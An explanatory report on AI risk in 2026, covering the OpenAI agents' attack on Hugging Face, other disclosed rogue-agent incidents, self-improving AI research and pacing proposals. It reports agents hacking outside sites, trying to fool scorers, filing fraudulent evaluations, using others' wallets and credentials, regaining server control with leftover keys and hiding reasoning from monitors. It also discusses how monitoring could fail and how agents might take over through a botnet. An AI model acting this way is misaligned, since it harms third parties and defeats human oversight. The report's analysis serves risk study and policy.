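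METR acknowledges the weaknesses in its evidence. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which may be the most important question. One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI should grant the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

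### Other incidents

After the attack, OpenAI began to publish cases in which its agents had acted against its wishes. It had published 19 by October 16, 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest happened in January and the latest on October 6. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

In one case from June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. It wrote repeatedly in its notes about whether this was ethical, but went ahead. In another, a GPT-5.6 Sol model needed to make a payment to finish a task. It found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports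 on an evaluation. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that six cases OpenAI disclosed in September included hidden errors, misused credentials and files that a model had moved online.

Outsiders discovered some of the activity before OpenAI disclosed it. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks. It said it had not disclosed them because the episode was similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). A few days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers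 had traced the agents to at least 12 other sites.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models also hacked outside companies in three cases, which Anthropic blamed on a contractor that had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

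These cases show that misaligned behavior is widespread, but not how often it happens. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and its reviews covered millions of runs. The nineteen cases could be nearly all the serious ones, or only those that someone happened to catch. Many of the cases also occurred in training or testing, where the companies had removed some safeguards that ordinary users' agents have.

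### Staff fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen sources who know the internal debates. They say these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

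The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results that an outsider could check. But the sources have seen the models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already acknowledged part of the problem. The blogger Zvi quotes him telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused training of its next model for two weeks and put a larger one on hold.

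The sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. METR could reconstruct the agents' motives from the July evidence because the agents wrote such frank notes, including which scorer they wanted to trick and how. If newer models stop writing such things down, investigators will know much less about the next incident.

OpenAI responded to Axios by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's point about internal models is sound, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

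### From an incident to a catastrophe

Nothing in this record comes close to a global catastrophe, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Chin also complains that people who warn of extinction rarely explain, step by step, how AI would go from its present abilities to causing it.

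*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps that an explanation of AI-caused extinction must include. An initial failure must have serious effects in the world, those effects must spread, and attempts to stop them must fail. The result would be a catastrophe, which would become existential only if survival or recovery also failed. Each step needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the previous one. For misaligned agents, the most important steps are gaining access to important systems, staying in them, acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and, finally, causing harm that nobody can undo.

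The evidence is strongest for agents' ability to gain access to systems. Agents have repeatedly entered systems without the owners' permission, and at Hugging Face they did it by using previously unknown flaws. It is conjecture that they could do the same to a power grid or a weapons laboratory. Such places may have stronger defenses than a technology company, or they may have older software and fewer people watching.

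There is also some evidence that what a group of agents learns can persist, even though no individual agent lasted more than a few days. OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, and agents built another within two days. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the server. Nobody has seen agents survive for long outside their developer's systems while people were hunting for them.

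Agents have also obtained small resources, such as other people's logins, a rented workspace and the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. Running hundreds of copies of a leading model takes a lot of specialized hardware, and in July OpenAI was supplying it. To become independent, a group of agents would have to copy the model itself to computers that its developer did not control, and then keep paying for those computers or keep their use secret, neither of which happened in the July attack.

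The Hugging Face case is most reassuring about resistance to shutdown, because the agents did not put their own survival first. When they lost access on July 13, some noted that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. Others had already accepted the certain failure of their own task, which one message called "permadeath", to help the group. But a shutdown can be slow even if no agent resists it. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, then found another version running and stopped it on July 29.

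No incident has caused irreversible harm on a large scale. Sienicki and Sienicki analyze extinction separately from an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent loss of human influence. Extinction needs the most explaining, because people live in many places under very different conditions, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. A permanent loss of influence might not require a disaster and could happen gradually as people hand over more decisions to AI.

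A fairly small improvement in agents' ability at each remaining step can greatly increase the overall danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents have gained access somewhere and that each of the other four steps has a one-in-five chance of following from the one before. The chance of completing all four is then 0.2^4, or 0.16%. Over a hundred independent incidents, the chance that at least one would go all the way is about 15%. If more capable AI doubled the chance at every step, the figure for a single incident would rise sixteenfold, to about 2.6%. Real incidents would not be independent, since one good defense might stop all of them.

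Whether that happens depends on whether safeguards improve as well. Mills's sources say that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is growing. Sienicki and Sienicki write this gap as

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where the first term stands for AI's capabilities and the second for people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt what it does. They warn that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. Even if the gap is growing, existing safeguards may still be enough, and even a constant gap may already be dangerous.

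### Could agents take over the internet?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the later steps may be close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a group of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. Writing in September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027) such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to increase if AI grows more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

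This forecast assumes that the agents' alignment does not improve in the meantime. Amodei bases the timing on how fast AI is advancing, particularly now that it helps to build its own successors. The July attack gives the forecast some support, because hundreds of agents searched for weaknesses at once and could use each other's findings within hours. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and expects human attackers to use groups of agents like this deliberately, so a botnet of this kind would not require misaligned AI.

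But "the entire internet" is a much bigger target than Hugging Face, with billions of devices that run different software and have different owners. Agents would need a steady supply of new security flaws, because defenders fix the old ones, and they would have to keep control of machines that people were trying to clean. Most hijacked devices could follow simple orders but could not run a leading AI model, so the agents giving the orders would still need powerful computers. If those computers belonged to an AI company, the company could switch them off once it understood what was happening, though in July OpenAI took more than a week to do so.

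A botnet that controls a large fraction of the world's servers for a few days seems more realistic than permanent control of everything. The direct cost might be hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1% of what the world economy produces in a year and well short of a global catastrophe. The greater danger is that hospitals, payments and electricity could fail together for long enough to cause one. If agents become able to cause such failures while nobody can rely on their behavior, the transition period will have begun.

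Amodei also calls the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which is a slight exaggeration. Some did sacrifice their own tasks, but one agent deleted its risky experiment minutes before finishing because the benefit was too small, another tried to delay its promised sacrifice by two hours, and the group sometimes fell into conflict. Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI, although he says similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic and that every leading company should act as if this one had been its own.

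### Reasons for calm

OpenAI attributes the attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it gives customers' agents, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The blogger Dubach likewise says in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people should distinguish what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

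This is good news for people who use OpenAI's products. It is less reassuring about training and testing, where companies work with their newest models and sometimes turn off safeguards to measure the models. It also suggests that the right instructions suppressed the tendency without removing it. The investigators who went to OpenAI do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

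The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, which is more reassuring than the fact that it was detected. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, but OpenAI, which had the agents' notes and controlled the computers they ran on, did not recognize its own models until after Hugging Face had gone public. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one the world will get.

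The agents were trying to pass a test. They were not hostile, and they had no evident interest in Hugging Face beyond the test. An agent with such a narrow aim has little reason to keep any power it gains once the task is over. But a catastrophe does not require hostility, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Companies increasingly want agents for projects with no obvious end, such as running a business, and an over-persistent agent on such a project would have a lasting reason to hold on to money, computers and access.

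The strongest argument for calm is that the agents planned badly. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the check they feared did not exist. They confidently predicted when their computers would next restart and were wrong. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. This fits quite well with Owen Cotton-Barratt's view that AI near the human level would struggle to build an independent base of power. Agents like these could do a great deal of harm by accident, but taking and keeping control would require much better judgment. Developers are working hard to improve their agents' judgment because customers want it.

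## AI that speeds up AI research, and proposals to limit its pace

AI now does much of the work of building better AI. A model writes code and runs experiments, which helps its developer train a stronger model sooner. The stronger model speeds up work on the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces this change inside one company. From 2023, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. By 2025, agents were editing whole files, and in 2026 agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

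People still decide which problems are worth working on. If AI took over that job too, it could design and train its own successor, which could do the same, and people might not understand what had changed. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He distinguishes it from what companies have routinely used models to do for years, such as writing code that filters training data. He thinks AI may soon be capable of full RSI and that it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

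### Why the loop might speed up or slow down

Suppose each new AI makes research *s* times as fast as before, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much research because the easier discoveries come first. Each round of improvement then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. To use invented numbers, if the first round takes six months, *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, each round takes 80% as long as the one before. The rounds last 6 months, then 4.8, then about 3.8, and their total stays under 30 months however many there are. If *d* is 1.8 instead, each round takes 20% longer than the last, so progress slows even though every model is better at research than its predecessor.

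No real process could fit endless rounds into 30 months, and computing power would probably run short long before then. An AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment can still occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Anthropic lists chip production, power grid expansion and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits.

Human attention is another bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic expects code review to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as its AI model, Claude, writes it. The company already has Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws, which may ease the bottleneck, but only by relying less on people.

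For these reasons, a company's progress speeds up by less than its researchers do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times as large as the one it had observed for overall progress to double. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a gain that staff already report is nearly enough to double the pace.

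How quickly AI acquires research judgment also matters. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of judgment. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which a developer can check and therefore train for. The other is knowing whether a better score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used, assumes that judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both kinds improve at that rate, ronbodkin's model predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation per year of such progress, the predicted date is February 2029.

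Anthropic doubts that a shortage of good judgment will slow AI research for long. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up research even if it never has a great idea. But research may not keep accelerating, because a shortage of people with good judgment could limit it.

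### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal chat and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it.

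The ratings run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work that Anthropic measured, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The obvious weakness is that Claude both gathered and graded the evidence. If Claude overrates its own part, the true figure could be well below 26%, though a constant bias would affect the measured rise since February less. The figure also does not measure the speed of research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still did the slow parts that held up everything else.

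Anthropic has published other measurements that relate more directly to speed. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the code figure is almost certainly an overstatement and that the true gain in March was somewhat below the staff's estimate. METR (2026) found in a May review that a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

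Tests with fixed goals avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also tested models' judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64% itself. The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment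 than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

The most useful measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

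This estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

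METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, Redwood's conversion implies that Anthropic's researchers work four or five times as fast as they would without AI, close to what they said in March.

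Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace had already nearly doubled in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts a month before that, so if both findings are right, the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. The trend has lasted about a year and has a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so it cannot support such a precise date, but it makes the possibility hard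 to dismiss.

### Why speed makes the danger greater

Some faults in AI models take months to discover, as many of OpenAI's did, no matter how fast the models improve. If a fault stays hidden for four months and progress has doubled in speed, developers will by then be using models that would have taken eight months to reach at the old pace. They may have trained those models with the same fault or used the faulty model to help build them.

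People also check a shrinking share of what agents do. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions. IT之家 reports that an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions before the agent could act. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes roughly the 50 most serious to people. Oversight therefore depends on automated monitors detecting serious problems, and a monitor built for earlier agents might fail to distinguish a more capable agent's harmful actions from ordinary ones. A developer needs time to find out whether that has happened and then to build a better monitor.

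Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that most disagreement about the danger comes from disagreement about speed. Many people who are not worried expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will transform the physical world slowly, leaving time to notice problems and respond. Others expect very little time to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Many skeptics consider such timelines much too short.

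### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and agents had attacked Hugging Face.

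Amodei thinks that calls in 2023 to slow down AI development made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out long plans, so researchers could learn little from them about agents that do both. Researchers can learn about such agents from today's models. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

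Leaders of other AI companies were sympathetic. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had delayed its Astra model a few days earlier to strengthen its safeguards.

The US government's response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on September 29 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team and an independent outside evaluator each check that this monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee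 all three layers. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems.

The accord sets no limit on speed and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the companies were now accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have made those warnings harder to dismiss. But the accord does not penalize a company that ignores its committee, and it gives a careful company no assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

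In his November essay, Amodei therefore calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and let the government block models that are too dangerous. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the law.

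### Embedded evaluators and risk assessments

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Other limits depend on evaluators, although evaluators do not slow anything down themselves. For example, a rule against using a new model for research has little effect unless someone outside the company can check whether the company is following it.

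Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun to work with evaluators. METR spent eleven weeks there and found that progress had roughly doubled, which no outsider could have established from public data. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and the company could redact what METR wrote. Anthropic said it made redactions because the details might help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern in a race, but the redactions leave the public with conclusions and little of the evidence. An evaluator who could show everything to a government agency would avoid some of this problem.

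Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would not cover systems such as the one behind most of the July attack. Under his proposal, a frontier model would have to pass tests by a government agency or government-licensed organizations.

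A company may still judge its own risks too favorably. In May, METR found that the research automation part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In its more favorable *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is a poor warning if experts with access to private data cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

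### Waiting periods

A waiting period would stop a company from using a new frontier model to improve its successors until some time after training. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an expert agency lengthen the period. The company and outsiders could then look for faults in the model before it influences the next one.

The wait slows research by making people use an older model. Suppose new models double the speed of research every six months. A company whose research model is always 60 days old then works at about 80% of the speed its newest model would allow. If progress accelerated until research speed doubled every two months, the same wait would hold research to about half speed. A 14-day wait would allow about 95% in the slower case and 85% in the faster one. A waiting period therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it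 to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay: AI Futures itself, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and Gould and Bostock, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
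|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

Both waits delay superintelligence by more than their own length because they slow research again with each new model. The delay is still modest, since research continues with an only slightly worse model. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, while a 60-day wait provides about four months.

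Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. They assume that, from January 2027, the 60-to-90-day wait applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its model in many small steps. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the rapid phase of progress.

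The underlying model also holds the growth of computing power fixed at about 180% a year and assumes that AI's research judgment improves quickly. Changing only the assumption about hard-to-check judgment moved ronbodkin's forecast by 20 months, several times as much as any of these waits would. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

### Limits on computing power for AI research

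AI Futures prefers to limit the share of a company's computing power that can go to AI research, and would also use longer waiting periods. The cap would cover training new models, running experiments, and running the agents that do research. The company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or, depending on the rule, to do safety work.

In December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), a California bill with both measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would take effect on April 1, 2027, and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers could not use a model to automate frontier research until a set period had passed since its last change.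 During that period, they could still train it further, test it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

The advantage of a cap is that auditors can count the input it restricts, so nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous or new enough to trigger a wait. Anthropic has already published a breakdown of how it used its computing power during one week in July, so companies evidently can keep such records. Classifying the work is harder. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably might count as safety work, capabilities work or both, and a company would have a strong incentive to choose the label that left it more room under the cap.

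A cap on the share of computing power that companies may use for research also weakens as they buy more chips. In the AI Futures model, total computing power grows 2.8-fold each year. At that rate, if a rule halved the share for research, the amount of computing used for research would return to its old level in about eight months and then keep rising. To hold research to a steady pace, the law would have to keep lowering the permitted share or set a limit on the absolute amount.

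### Blocking models without a safety case

Amodei's last principle would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. The usual way to show this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The government could block internal use as well as commercial release, but would have to follow a set procedure so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret.

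In principle, the most sensible limit is to let developers move quickly where they have solved the safety problem and make them stop where they have not, because this ties the restriction to the danger itself. It would also reward companies for doing safety research, whereas a waiting period delays careful and careless companies equally.

Lifland thinks officials could not apply it reliably yet, because the science of assessing risk is too immature to settle disputes. METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's warning threshold supports this view. An official who had to block a company's most valuable product on such evidence would face lawsuits and political pressure, and might well give in. Lifland still wants the government to have this power, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh public safety against its own profits. A cap or a waiting period could slow research while people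 learned to write better safety cases.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if necessary. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.

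Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait matters more, provided that Anthropic keeps it up. But the six weeks were mainly for security and alignment, so the delay may help more than this small slowdown would if it makes the weights harder to steal or the model easier to trust. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether it does.

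Some readers suspect that the pause doesn't slow Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

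### Whether pacing is too weak or too costly

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic can no longer control its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress stops during each wait. Humanity would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in Gould and Bostock's model, which allows research to continue. Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when the only sane thing to do is stop.

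AI Futures agrees that the plan falls far short. Lifland does not believe that developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. On this view, solving the problem will take many years, more time than the United States can gain by slowing down unilaterally. AI Futures therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint agreement.

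In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the theory behind the plan. Amodei believes careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic can lead other companies to adopt better practices by competing with them. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate for superintelligence, and that Anthropic's success also speeds up its rivals.

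People disagree about whether Anthropic should stop on its own. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues against this with illustrative numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% of the time when somebody else does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. This assumes that others would build advanced AI just as soon without Anthropic. People who want Anthropic to stop expect the shock of a leading company giving up to change what governments and rival companies do. No precedent shows which side is right, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer with it in the race.

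The fear of losing the lead is a stronger argument against a long delay than a short one. Amodei puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's estimate is about right, a US waiting period of 60 to 90 days would leave American companies 3.5 to 5 months behind where they would otherwise have been by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. That is between a third and most of the lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. Amodei thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, and wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect its position.

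Pacing may also be hard to put into practice. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Any waiting period would need a definition, because companies use models for nearly every part of their work. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is meant to prevent the kind of agreement in which competitors voluntarily slow the development of their products.

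In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that any serious pause would be a mistake, because rapid progress depends on rising investment, which depends on market sentiment. A pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", and progress might never regain its momentum. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Investors might abandon companies that could no longer improve their products. But they would have much less reason to leave over a waiting period like the one in SB 27, because a company could sell its new model to customers as soon as it was ready.

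## Why one aligned system does not protect the world

Pacing would give AI companies more time to align their systems. If one company used that time to build a system it could trust completely, it would remove the danger from its own AI, but it could not stop others from building unaligned ones. The leading developers are so close in capability that others might build their own superintelligence within a year of the first aligned one. Even if nearly all of these systems were aligned, a single unaligned one could cause a catastrophe.

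### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Other technologies can pose the same problem as AI. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

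Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. It takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but the secret would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass. Out of billions of people, several hundred would probably each have destroyed a city.

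Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have very different motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them.

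Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. That is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. He mentions AI only as a possible source of Type 2a, but it could plausibly produce all four.

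| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | A possible version with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | A model that helps anybody make a pandemic virus |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | States that use superintelligence to attack before their rivals do |
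| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage | A much worse form of global warming | Employers and governments that replace people with AI, one job at a time |
| 0 | People would go ahead even if they all cooperated, because they misjudge the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A superintelligence that passes every test but is misaligned |

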